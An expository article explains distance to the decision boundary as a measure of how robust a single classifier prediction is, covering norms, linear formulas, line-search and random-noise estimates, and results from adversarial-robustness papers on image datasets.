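# Distance to the Decision Boundary as a Measure of How Robust One Prediction Is

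## What is the distance to the decision boundary?

The distance to the decision boundary is the length of the smallest change to an input that would alter the class a classifier predicts for it. It measures how robust that one prediction is. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might use the pixel values of a photograph to predict "dog" or "horse", or a few facts about a loan applicant to predict "will repay" or "will default". An input of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into regions, one per class. Some small change to the input will alter the prediction for a point near the boundary of its region, but none will for a point deep inside.

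Most classifiers, including neural networks, compute a number for each class, called the class score or logit, and predict the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definition. When the scores vary smoothly with the input, each score also has a gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the score rises as that feature increases. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so it is useful for finding the boundary.

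Researchers became interested in this distance largely because they discovered that the decision boundary of an ordinary neural network lies very close to ordinary inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change the prediction. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network classifies as a whale, next to an almost unchanged copy that it classifies as a turtle.

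Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network with ordinary training classified about 95% of them correctly. When a search could change each photograph by a straight-line distance of up to 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to about 2%. Spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 values, a change of that size moves each value by little more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to make predictions withstand small changes, moves the boundary farther away. With it, accuracy fell only from about 91% to about 80% at the same distance. The searches covered just 100 photographs, so the figures are rough, but the differences are far too large for that to matter.

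### The definition

A norm is a rule for measuring length. The change to the input, δ, has one entry per feature. The l2 norm of δ is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For example, the change (3, 4) has length 5 in l2, 4 in l-infinity and 7 in l1. All three are lp norms, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with l-infinity as the limit as p goes to infinity.

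Now let k(x) be the class that the classifier predicts for the input x. The boundary distance, which some papers call the input margin, is

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) }.

The definition uses the infimum, or greatest lower bound, instead of the minimum because the scores tie exactly on the boundary, where the predicted class may not have changed yet. Any step past the boundary, however small, changes it.

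*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) describes d(x) both as the smallest class-changing length and as the largest radius within which the prediction stays constant. These descriptions agree because d(x) is the infimum of the lengths of all class-changing δ. If a radius is no larger than d(x), no class-changing δ is shorter than that radius, so the prediction is constant within it. If the radius is larger than d(x), some class-changing δ is shorter than it, so the prediction is not constant. Searches for a nearby class-changing point use the first description, while proofs of robustness use the second.

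### The linear case

The distance has an exact formula for a linear classifier with two classes. This classifier computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. It predicts one class when f(x) is positive and the other when f(x) is negative. The boundary is where f(x) = 0, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general.

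To land on the boundary, a change δ has to cancel the score, so it must satisfy w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of given length can do:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Putting the two together gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. Some δ always achieves equality, so the right-hand side is the distance:

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the change. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) credits the dual-norm rule to Mangasarian (1999). The l2 version is the point-to-line distance formula from school geometry.

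Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Distance | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 5 | 20/5 = 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| l-infinity | 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |
| l1 | 4 | 20/4 = 5 | (3, −1) |

The classifier and the input are the same in every row, but the shortest route to the boundary differs. In l2 it runs perpendicular to the boundary. In l-infinity it lowers both features by 20/7, because once one feature has moved that far, moving the other equally far doesn't increase the l-infinity length. In l1 it changes only the feature with the largest weight. For any single change, the l-infinity length is at most the l2 length, which is at most the l1 length, so the three distances always come in this order. A reported distance of 4 is therefore hard to interpret unless the norm is named.

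With more than two classes there is one linear score per class, f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. Call the predicted class c. A rival k overtakes it where f_c − f_k crosses zero, and this difference is itself linear, with weights w_c − w_k. The two-class formula therefore applies to each pair, and the boundary distance is the smallest of the results:

d(x) = min over k ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_c − w_k‖_q.

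Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues picture the region of the predicted class as a polyhedron whose flat faces are the pairwise boundaries. The distance to the decision boundary is then the distance to the nearest face, which may not be the boundary with the second-placed class. Suppose the predicted class leads the second-placed class by 2, with weight difference (1, 0), and leads the third-placed class by 6, with weight difference (3, 4). Dividing each lead by the l2 norm of its weight difference gives a distance of 2/1 = 2 to the boundary with the second-placed class and 6/5 = 1.2 to the boundary with the third. The third-placed class is closer despite the larger lead because that lead can shrink faster as the input moves.

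In a deep network the pairwise boundaries are curved, no such formula exists, and computing the distance exactly is intractable in general. Near a given point, the linear formula still gives an approximation, with the gradient of f_c − f_k replacing the weights.

### From the margin of a training set to the margin of one input

The formula is much older than the worry about neural networks. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, trace linear decision surfaces back to R. A. Fisher's work of 1936 and Rosenblatt's perceptrons of 1962. Many hyperplanes may separate the same two groups of training examples. In 1965, Vapnik proposed that the best one for new data is the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the closest examples on either side. The support vector machine extends this method in two ways. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm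 for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, extended it to curved boundaries by separating the examples linearly in a transformed space, and Cortes and Vapnik extended it to data that no hyperplane separates without error.

The literature uses "margin" for two different quantities. The functional margin is the raw score, with a sign that shows whether the point is on the correct side. The geometric margin is that score divided by ‖w‖, which makes it a distance. Multiplying w and b by 10 in the example above raises the score from 20 to 200 and ‖w‖ in l2 from 5 to 50, but the distance is still 4 and no prediction changes. Boser and colleagues note that infinitely many solutions differ only in this scaling. They therefore fix the product of the margin and ‖w‖ at 1, so that maximising the margin means minimising ‖w‖. In networks, the logit margin, which is the gap between the two highest class scores,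 is also a functional margin, so whether it can stand in for the distance has to be checked for each model.

A support vector machine's margin is a property of a whole training set, and researchers wanted a large one to improve accuracy on new data. They turned to single inputs with the study of adversarial examples, which Mickisch and colleagues trace to work by Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. If a tiny change can flip the label of a particular photograph, it is natural to measure how small that change can be. By 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were defining a classifier's robustness "at point x" as the l2 length of the smallest change to x that alters its label.

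A support vector machine is designed to maximize the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training examples, but ordinary network training can shrink this distance. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the estimated distance of 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images while a network learned to classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The average jumped after the first pass through the data, then gradually fell and never returned to its peak, even while the error rate was still improving. Adversarial training greatly reduced this decline. They found evidence against two possible explanations, overfitting and a lack of model capacity, so the cause remains unknown.

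### True label or predicted label

Training examples come with their correct labels, but new inputs usually don't. Papers that appear to measure the same thing can differ in how they handle the missing label.

One convention measures from the true label: the distance is the length of the smallest change that makes the prediction wrong. An input that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change at all, so its distance is zero. The other convention, which is the one in the definition above, measures from the predicted label: the distance is the length of the smallest change that makes the prediction different, right or wrong. A misclassified input then has a positive distance like any other. Suppose that the point (3, 4) in the example really belongs to the negative class. Its l2 distance is 0 from the true label and 4 from the predicted label. (Its signed geometric margin, in the support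 vector tradition, is −4.)

The conventions agree for correctly classified inputs, so the difference doesn't affect the many papers that measure only those. Paiton and colleagues, for instance, write their condition in terms of the correct class but measure only images that their networks classify correctly. Averages over a full test set can differ, because measuring from the true label gives misclassified inputs a distance of 0. If 90 inputs are correct with distance 1 and 10 are wrong with distance 0.5 from the predicted label, the average is 0.90 from the true label and 0.95 from the predicted one.

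The choice of label also affects the meaning of the share of inputs whose distance exceeds some radius. With true-label distances, this share is the accuracy that remains when an adversary may make any change up to that radius. Predicted-label distances also count wrong predictions that no change within the radius would alter. Ngnawé and colleagues measure from the predicted label, so they count only the correctly classified inputs when they compare their distances with accuracy under attack.

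When a classifier is in use, the true label is normally unknown, so only the predicted-label distance is available. This distance also has some advantages in the laboratory. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lie on average significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Distances from the true label could not have shown this, because they are zero by definition for every misclassified image. The drawback of the predicted-label distance is that it can be large even when the prediction is wrong.

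### Why a point gives an upper bound and only a proof gives a lower one

Even if the formula in the linear example were unknown, we could find an upper bound on the boundary distance by evaluating the score at chosen points. The origin (0, 0) has score −5, so it belongs to the other class. It is 5 away from x in l2, so the boundary distance is at most 5. The point (0.5, 0.8) has score −0.3 and is about 4.06 away, which lowers the bound to about 4.06. Any point in a different class from x gives an upper bound, however it was found, and a single evaluation of the classifier confirms its class. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses adversarial examples as upper bounds on the distance to the boundary.

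Testing individual points cannot prove a lower bound on the distance. A lower bound of r means that no change shorter than r alters the class, and there are infinitely many such changes. Even if a million points inside the radius keep the original class, another might not. In the linear case, Hölder's inequality covers all the changes at once. A change of l2 length below 4 moves the score by less than 5 × 4 = 20, which is not enough to bring a score of 20 down to zero. Researchers call a radius with such a proof a certified radius, and here it equals the true distance.

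When the boundary is curved, knowing one boundary point, even the foot of a perpendicular from x to the boundary, doesn't prove how far x is from the boundary, because another part of the boundary may be closer. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes a way of building test cases for programs that prove robustness. The method starts from a point on the boundary and places the input slightly more than a radius ε away, along a direction perpendicular to the boundary there. The case counts as robust only after a separate global check confirms that no other branch of the boundary enters the ball of radius ε around the input.

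Most published distances for deep networks are lengths of perturbations that change the predicted class, so they are upper bounds on the true distance. Mickisch and colleagues acknowledge this about their estimates. They run the DeepFool search on each image and, where it fails, add random noise and try again until they find a perturbation that changes the class. The true distance may be shorter than the reported one, so a weak search makes a prediction look more robust than it is.

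## How does a search along one line find the boundary?

The boundary of a deep network may curve through thousands of dimensions, which makes the point nearest to an input hard to find. A line search simplifies the problem by moving away from the input along one straight line until the predicted class changes. The distance moved is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

Let the score gap f be the score of the class predicted at the input x minus the highest score of any other class. Let v be a direction of l2 length 1, and let g(t) = f(x + tv), so t is the distance from x. The gap is positive at t = 0, and the prediction changes once g drops below zero. The task is to find the smallest positive t at which g(t) = 0.

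### Bisection and the first crossing

Bisection starts with an interval from t = 0, where g is positive, to some larger value b, where g is negative, so the two ends lie in different classes. It evaluates the network at the midpoint and keeps the half where g still has opposite signs at the two ends. Since g is continuous, it can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, so the remaining interval always contains a crossing. Each evaluation halves the interval, so 14 evaluations shrink an interval of length 12 to less than 0.001. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives about 20 evaluations per direction as the usual number for a precision of 0.001.

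Bisection needs only the predicted class at each point, so it works even when the scores and gradients are hidden. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses it this way, bisecting between the input and a point already known to be in another class. When there are more than two classes, a search for the boundary between two particular classes, as in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), can fail if the midpoint belongs to neither. This problem disappears if any change of class counts, because every midpoint is then either in the original class or outside it.

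A more serious problem is that bisection may not find the first crossing. Take g(t) = −(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 5) on the interval from 0 to 12. The line leaves the original class at 1, re-enters it at 2 and leaves again at 5. Bisection first tests t = 6, where g is negative, and keeps the interval from 0 to 6. It then tests t = 3, where g is positive, and keeps the interval from 3 to 6. This interval excludes the first crossing, so bisection converges to 5. The result is still a valid upper bound on the distance to the boundary, but it is five times the distance to the first crossing.

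Brau, Rossolini and colleagues reduce this risk by shrinking the interval before they bisect it, in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They test b, b/2, b/4 and so on, up to a fixed number of halvings, and take the smallest tested value at which g is negative as the new upper end. In the example, g is negative at 12 and 6, positive at 3, negative at 1.5, and positive at 0.75 and below. Bisection between 0 and 1.5 then converges to 1, the first crossing. The halving has to continue past the positive value at 3, because bisection from an upper end of 6 would again converge to 5.

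Halving can still step over a narrow region of another class. If the line re-entered the original class at 1.2 instead of 2, none of the tested values would fall between 1 and 1.2, and the method would return 5 again. Knowing a limit on the slope of g would prevent such misses. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, it has no zero within a distance g(t)/L of t. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, point out that this limit, called the Lipschitz constant, can be used to decide how finely to sample a line. The steps that guarantee no misses can be very small. In the original example, the slope reaches a size of 257 at t = 12, so the first safe step is only 10/257, or about 0.04.

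Repeated crossings occur in trained networks. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10 and examined the straight lines between pairs of correctly classified ship images. About 89% of the lines stayed inside the "ship" region. The other 11% must cross the boundary at least twice, since they start and end in the same class.

### Newton's method and the first-order estimate

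Newton's method uses the slope of g as well as its value. The next point is where the tangent at the current point reaches zero, t − g(t)/g′(t). Starting from 0 in the example above, the method moves to 0.588, 0.886, 0.987 and 1.000. Each step needs a gradient, but a few steps are enough when g is nearly straight. However, a nearly flat tangent can put the next point far past the first crossing, since no interval limits the size of the step.

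The usual choice of direction is the one in which the score gap shrinks fastest, v = −∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂. The first Newton step in this direction has length

f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂.

This first-order estimate of the boundary distance uses the exact formula for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights. In *FaiR-N*, Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020) credit its use in neural networks to Elsayed and colleagues. The estimate requires only one gradient and is computed without checking where the class changes.

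An example with a curved boundary shows how this estimate differs from a line search. Suppose a classifier predicts one class inside the ellipse x₁²/4 + x₂² = 1 and another outside it, with f(x) = 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂². At the input (1, 0.2), the gap is 0.71 and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.4), which has length 0.640.

| Method | Distance | End point |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.71/0.640 ≈ 1.11 | (1.87, 0.89) |
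| Line search along the gradient | 0.697 | (1.54, 0.64) |
| True nearest boundary point | about 0.632 | (1.23, 0.79) |

The first-order estimate is 75% too long because it uses the initial rate at which the gap shrinks, and the gap shrinks faster and faster toward the boundary. The line search removes this error by finding where the line actually crosses the boundary. Its remaining error of about 10% comes from the direction of the line. The shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, so the ideal direction is that of the gradient at the nearest boundary point. The search instead follows the gradient at the input, which points about 30 degrees away from that direction.

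The first-order estimate can also be too short. In the bisection example, it is 10/17, or about 0.59, but the first crossing is at 1 because the slope flattens along the way. The estimate is therefore neither an upper bound nor a lower bound.

The estimate also depends on whether it is calculated from raw scores or probabilities. Networks often convert raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which does not move the boundary. For two classes whose logits differ by z, the estimate from the logits is z/‖∇z‖₂. Sharma and colleagues derive the corresponding estimate from the probabilities, which simplifies to sinh(z)/‖∇z‖₂. At z = 5, this is about 15 times as large. A line search gives the same answer either way, because the difference in logits and the difference in probabilities have gradients in the same direction and reach zero at the same points.

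Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested both methods on their ship-and-plane network by comparing the distances with those to the closest boundary points they could find by optimisation. The first-order estimate was too short by a factor of about 2 for inputs within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some inputs farther away. Searching in the same direction for the crossing gave distances that averaged 1.06 times the distance to the closest point found. For 7% of the images, the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

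An average error of 6% is encouraging, but this network was unusually simple. It had two classes and smooth activation functions, and its input was only 200 features summarising each image, instead of the image's pixels. The line searches that Brau and colleagues ran on larger networks did much worse.

### Which gradient to follow with many classes

With more than two classes, each rival to the predicted class has its own score gap and its own gradient. Brau and colleagues propose two strategies for handling this. Closest Boundary runs a separate line search for every rival, along the gradient of the gap to that rival, and returns the shortest distance. Fast Outer Boundary runs a single search along the gradient of the gap to the class with the second-highest score, and stops when any class scores higher than the predicted one.

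In the three-class linear example from the previous section, a single search misses a closer part of the boundary. Fast Outer Boundary searches only towards the second-placed class and reaches the boundary at a distance of 2. Closest Boundary also searches towards the third-placed class, reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.2, and returns that closer result.

Closest Boundary takes more computation than Fast Outer Boundary, since a classifier with 43 classes needs 42 searches instead of one. It also isn't guaranteed to give the shorter distance. Each of its searches checks for only one other class, so it may pass the point where a third class becomes the prediction, which is where Fast Outer Boundary stops.

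### A limit on the error near the boundary

Brau and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a line search along the gradient can overshoot. Let d(x) be the true l2 distance and t(x) the distance to the first crossing along the gradient line. For a classifier with two classes and any angle α between 0 and 45 degrees, there is a radius σ such that every input closer than σ to the boundary satisfies

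d(x) ≤ t(x) ≤ 2cos(α) · d(x).

The left-hand inequality holds for any crossing. The right-hand inequality is new, and it means that the distance found by the line search is at most 2cos(α) times the true distance, where 2cos(α) lies between √2 and 2. Applying the result to each score gap that a strategy uses extends it to many classes.

The proof relies on two properties that hold close to a smooth boundary. Let p be the nearest boundary point and r its distance from x.

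1. The gradient at x points within an angle α of the gradient at p, so the line runs in nearly the ideal direction.
2. The boundary around p is nearly flat. It fits between two parallel planes, each at a distance βr from p, where β = cos(2α).

Once the line reaches the far plane, it must have crossed the boundary. That plane is a perpendicular distance of r + βr from x, so a line at most α off the perpendicular reaches it within a length of (1 + cos 2α)r/cos α = 2cos(α) · r.

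A larger α gives a tighter limit, even though it permits a worse direction, because β shrinks as α grows and the theorem then requires a flatter boundary. A stricter requirement on either the direction or the flatness means that an input has to be closer to the boundary. Brau and colleagues balance the two requirements at an angle of about 43 degrees, where the factor is 1.461.

The theorem assumes that the score gap is infinitely differentiable, that its gradient is nonzero everywhere on the boundary, and that the boundary doesn't extend to infinity. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions fail in general. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so put kinks in the scores. They respond that a suitable smooth function could stand in for the network on the region containing the data.

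This may rescue the existence of a radius, but the radius could be too small to be useful. At the factor of 1.461, their formula guarantees the theorem up to a distance of

½(1 − cos α) · (smallest ‖∇f‖) / (largest ‖∇²f‖),

where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives and both extremes cover a neighbourhood of the boundary. A smooth function that closely follows a kink has very large second derivatives there, which makes this distance tiny. Even for the ellipse, which has no kinks, the formula gives less than 0.07. The input at (1, 0.2) is 0.632 from the boundary, so the formula doesn't cover it, although its line search is only 1.10 times too long.

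If σ were known, a line search would yield a certified radius. Every input is either at least σ from the boundary or, by the theorem, at least t(x)/1.461 from it, so no change shorter than the smaller of the two could alter the prediction. But computing σ requires bounds on the derivatives throughout a neighbourhood of the boundary, which Brau and colleagues say are hard to obtain for general deep networks.

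### What the line search measured on four datasets

Brau and colleagues compared their strategies with two gradient-guided searches, DeepFool and an iterative penalty search. DeepFool recomputes the gradient after each step, while the penalty search minimises the length of the change plus a penalty for staying in the original class. They used a separate network for each of four datasets, which were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives their average l2 distances, with bisection used for the line search.

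| Dataset | Closest Boundary | Fast Outer Boundary | DeepFool | Iterative penalty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.645 | 1.804 | 1.707 | 1.325 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.740 | 0.831 | 0.549 | 0.416 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.093 | 1.088 | 0.723 | 0.493 |
| GTSRB | 3.665 | 4.885 | 3.137 | 2.620 |

Distances in different rows aren't comparable, because the datasets differ in image size and scaling. Within each row, all four numbers are averages of upper bounds, so the smallest is the most accurate. The penalty search has the smallest average in every row. On MNIST, the Closest Boundary average is 24% longer than the penalty search's but shorter than DeepFool's. On CIFAR-10, it is 2.2 times as long as the penalty search's. The theorem limits the overestimate to a factor of 2 for images close enough to the boundary, so at least some of the CIFAR-10 images must lie too far away.

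The line search works better for inputs closer to the boundary, as the theorem would suggest. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) published a revised version of the paper under the same title, and averaged only over inputs fairly near the boundary, which for CIFAR-10 meant images within 0.5 of it. The average distances were 0.483 for Closest Boundary with bisection, 0.346 for DeepFool and 0.289 for the penalty search, so the line search's average was about 1.7 times the penalty search's.

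The line search is useful because it takes much less computation than the penalty search. In the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, bisection took about 17 evaluations of the network per class, only one of which needed a gradient. The penalty search took more than 50,000 evaluations, each with a gradient.

### Does the guarantee hold in practice?

Brau and colleagues couldn't compute σ, so they estimated it from a random 60% of the test images. For each image, they compared the line-search distance with a reference distance from the penalty search. Their estimate of σ was the smallest reference distance for which the line-search distance was more than 1.461 times as long. With Closest Boundary and bisection, the estimates were 0.59 for MNIST, 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.58 for GTSRB.

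These radii cover few inputs. In the 2023 version, 852 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were within the estimated radius. For an image with the average line-search distance of 1.093, dividing by 1.461 would suggest a safe distance of 0.75, but the theorem would support a safe distance of at most σ, estimated here at 0.13.

The estimates also depend on the root-finding method. With Newton's method, the CIFAR-10 radius fell from 0.13 to 0.01, even though the average distances barely changed. Brau and colleagues suspect that Newton's method sometimes misses the first crossing. A single miss close to the boundary is enough to shrink the radius sharply, even when there are too few misses to change the average much.

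They then tested the guarantee by running four adversarial attacks on each image, limiting every change to the line-search distance divided by 1.461. If the estimated radius were correct, the theorem would rule out a successful attack on any image inside it. Attacks succeeded on one Fashion-MNIST image and one CIFAR-10 image. (The 2023 version repeats these counts in its text, but a figure caption gives three and five.) These failures are rare, but they show that the estimated radius is too large for those two networks.

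The estimate probably errs in this direction for two reasons. First, it comes from a sample, and an image outside the sample may violate the limit closer to the boundary. Second, the reference distances are upper bounds from a search. When a reference distance is too long, the line search looks more accurate than it is, and a violation can go unnoticed. Brau and colleagues found in 2023 that DeepFool or another fast search occasionally found a shorter distance than the penalty search, so they switched to the shortest distance from any of the three. This lowered the CIFAR-10 reference average from 0.289 to 0.283, but the new reference is still an upper bound.

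Against this improved reference, the line-search distance divided by 1.461 failed as a lower bound for 0.12% to 0.54% of the images inside the estimated radius, depending on the dataset. CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound by sampling gradients around the input, failed for 32% to 67% of the same images, but Brau and colleagues allowed it only 20 gradient evaluations instead of the recommended 512,000. The comparison favours the line search when computation is limited, but it doesn't show how accurate CLEVER can be. Neither estimate is a certified radius for these networks, because the line search relies on an estimated σ and CLEVER relies on sampled gradients.

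The 2023 version ends by proposing that researchers design more regular networks, for which the theorem would cover more inputs. Signed distance classifiers take this idea much further. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes them as two-class models designed so that the gradient of the score gap has an l2 length of exactly 1. If a smooth score gap has this property throughout a region around the boundary, its absolute value near the boundary equals the distance to the boundary. The first-order estimate and the line search then both give the true distance, and one evaluation of the network is enough to compute it.

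## What do random directions and noise reveal?

Some classifiers return only a predicted class, with no scores or gradients for choosing the direction of a line search. The simplest substitute is to search along many random directions and keep the shortest distance to the boundary. This works well in two or three dimensions, but it greatly overestimates the distance for an image with thousands of features.

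### Why random lines cross so far away

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at l2 distance r from the input. Let n be the direction that points straight at it and u a random direction, both of length 1. A step of length t along u covers a distance of t(u·n) towards the boundary, so the line crosses it at

t = r / (u·n).

Here u·n is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If it is negative, the line leads away from the boundary and never crosses it.

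In d dimensions, the squared entries of the random direction u add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. Because u is equally likely to point any way, the cosine u·n has the same distribution as any single entry of u. Its typical size is therefore 1/√d, so a random direction typically crosses the boundary at around √d times the true distance.

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. The cosine multiplied by √d closely follows a standard normal distribution, which gives these typical values:

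| Random directions tried | Best cosine | Shortest crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One that faces the boundary (median) | 0.012 | 82r |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 17r |
| 1,000,000 | 0.088 | 11r |

Testing a thousand times more random directions shortens the distance found by only a third, because large cosines are extremely rare. A crossing within 2r needs a cosine of at least 0.5, and finding one would take more than 10¹⁹⁰ random directions. The number of directions needed for a cosine of c grows roughly as e^(dc²/2). *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* gives a bound of the same exponential form for directions whose entries are all +1 or −1.

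Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend the √d law from a random line to a random subspace of m dimensions, where a search can choose the best direction. The part of n inside such a subspace typically has length √(m/d), so the nearest crossing within the subspace is at about √(d/m) · r. A random subspace with only 1% of the dimensions therefore contains a crossing at about 10r. Their proven limits are loose for a single line. With two classes and 3,072 features, one choice of their parameters puts the crossing between about 17r and 1,800r, with a probability above 70%. The limits are much tighter for subspaces of 250 or more dimensions.

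Their result also covers curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. To measure curvature, they find the largest ball that can touch the boundary at each point, on each side, without crossing it. The smallest of these balls has radius R. A random line meets a flat boundary roughly √d · r to the side of the nearest point. Over that sideways distance, a boundary with radius R bends away from its tangent plane by about dr²/(2R), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than dr/2.

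The theorem has a stricter condition, which requires R to be at least 15,000r for a single line through a CIFAR-10 image. If r is 0.1, R must be at least 1,500, while the two most distant valid images are 55 apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates were very accurate for the networks they tested.

### Empirical Boundary Distance

Researchers have nevertheless used random directions to measure robustness. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) moved away from each CIFAR-10 image along 1,000 random orthogonal directions, tested the predicted class at fixed intervals, and recorded the minimum and median distances at which it changed. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) used this kind of search to score a whole network. Their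 score, Empirical Boundary Distance, is the minimum distance over the random directions, averaged over many inputs.

Both papers give root-mean-square (RMS) distances, which are l2 distances divided by √d. He and colleagues tested points every 2 RMS units along each random line, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On the same network, a gradient-guided search changed the class at an average distance of 0.824, so even the first test point on each line was more than twice as far away.

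Making the directions orthogonal helps little, since random directions in high dimensions are already nearly orthogonal. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, He and colleagues searched both ways along a complete set of 784 orthogonal directions. If the boundary were flat, the shortest of these 1,568 searches would still typically reach it at about 8r.

An overestimate would matter less if it were the same for every network, because the networks would still rank in the same order. Results from He and colleagues suggest that it varies. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the average distance found by the gradient-guided search from 0.073 to 0.088 but reduced the distance along random directions. On CIFAR-10, it increased both.

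Guo and colleagues compared Empirical Boundary Distance with a second score, the number of small steps that a gradient-guided attack needs to change the class. On CIFAR-10, both scores put the ordinary network below all four adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they disagreed:

| ImageNet network | Empirical Boundary Distance | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.2 | 2.2 |
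| Adversarial training (PAT) | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial training (SAT) | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial training (ALP) | 45.2 | 3.0 |

The ordinary network has the second-largest Empirical Boundary Distance but needs the fewest attack steps. The attack is better evidence about the nearest boundary point because it searches for a short path to the boundary rather than relying on chance. A large distance along random directions shows mainly that the network tolerates random changes.

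The limits on pixel values cause another problem. If r is 0.1, the median crossing of a flat boundary is at a distance of 8.2, which changes a typical pixel value by about 38 steps out of 255. Many pixels would leave the valid range. Some searches clip these pixels to the nearest valid value, but this bends the line. Paiton and colleagues recreated the clipped directions that He and colleagues used for 100 MNIST images and found that no two were still orthogonal, so the search no longer covered the space evenly.

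### Estimating the distance from a flip rate

Random noise can give a much better estimate if we count how often it changes the prediction. Suppose we add Gaussian noise to the input, drawing a separate value for each feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The part of the noise that points towards a flat boundary is itself normal with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of features. The prediction flips when this part exceeds r, so the flip rate is

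μ = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for r gives

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, work through a case with σ = 0.1 and a flip rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, typically σ√d, or about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image. In three dimensions, it would typically be only 0.17, shorter than the distance to the boundary.

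Noise can therefore rarely change a prediction even when the boundary is more than 20 times closer to the original image than the noisy copies are. Estimating r from the flip rate also takes little compute. With 1,000 noisy copies and a true flip rate of 1%, the sampling error in r is around 5%, whereas the best of 1,000 random line searches overestimates r by a factor of 17. The noise estimate is more accurate because it assumes a shape for the boundary and extrapolates from it. Randomized smoothing, a way of proving certified radii, uses a closely related formula.

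### How curvature breaks the formula

If the boundary is curved, the estimate can be far too short or far too long. Suppose there are again 3,072 features and σ = 0.1, and the boundary is a sphere centred on the input. The noise has a typical length of 5.54, with a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so a sphere with a radius of 5.71 produces a flip rate of 1%. The formula then estimates a distance of 0.23, although the boundary is 5.71 away in every direction.

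Now suppose the other class fills a ball of radius 10 whose nearest point is only 0.05 from the input. A noisy input lands inside the ball only if the noise has a component of about 1.6 towards the centre, which is 16 standard deviations. No realistic sample would contain a flip, so the input would seem very far from the boundary.

The formula can also underestimate the distance when there are several flat boundaries. If nine boundaries are perpendicular to one another, each at a distance of 0.23, the combined flip rate is about 8.6%. A single boundary would produce that rate at a distance of 0.14, so the formula gives 0.14.

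For a gently curved boundary, the error depends on the combined curvature in all directions. Noise moves the input sideways by about σ in each direction, and the curvature in that direction makes the boundary closer or farther away. Curvature towards the input in some directions can cancel curvature away from it in others, and strong curvature in a few directions may have little effect on the total.

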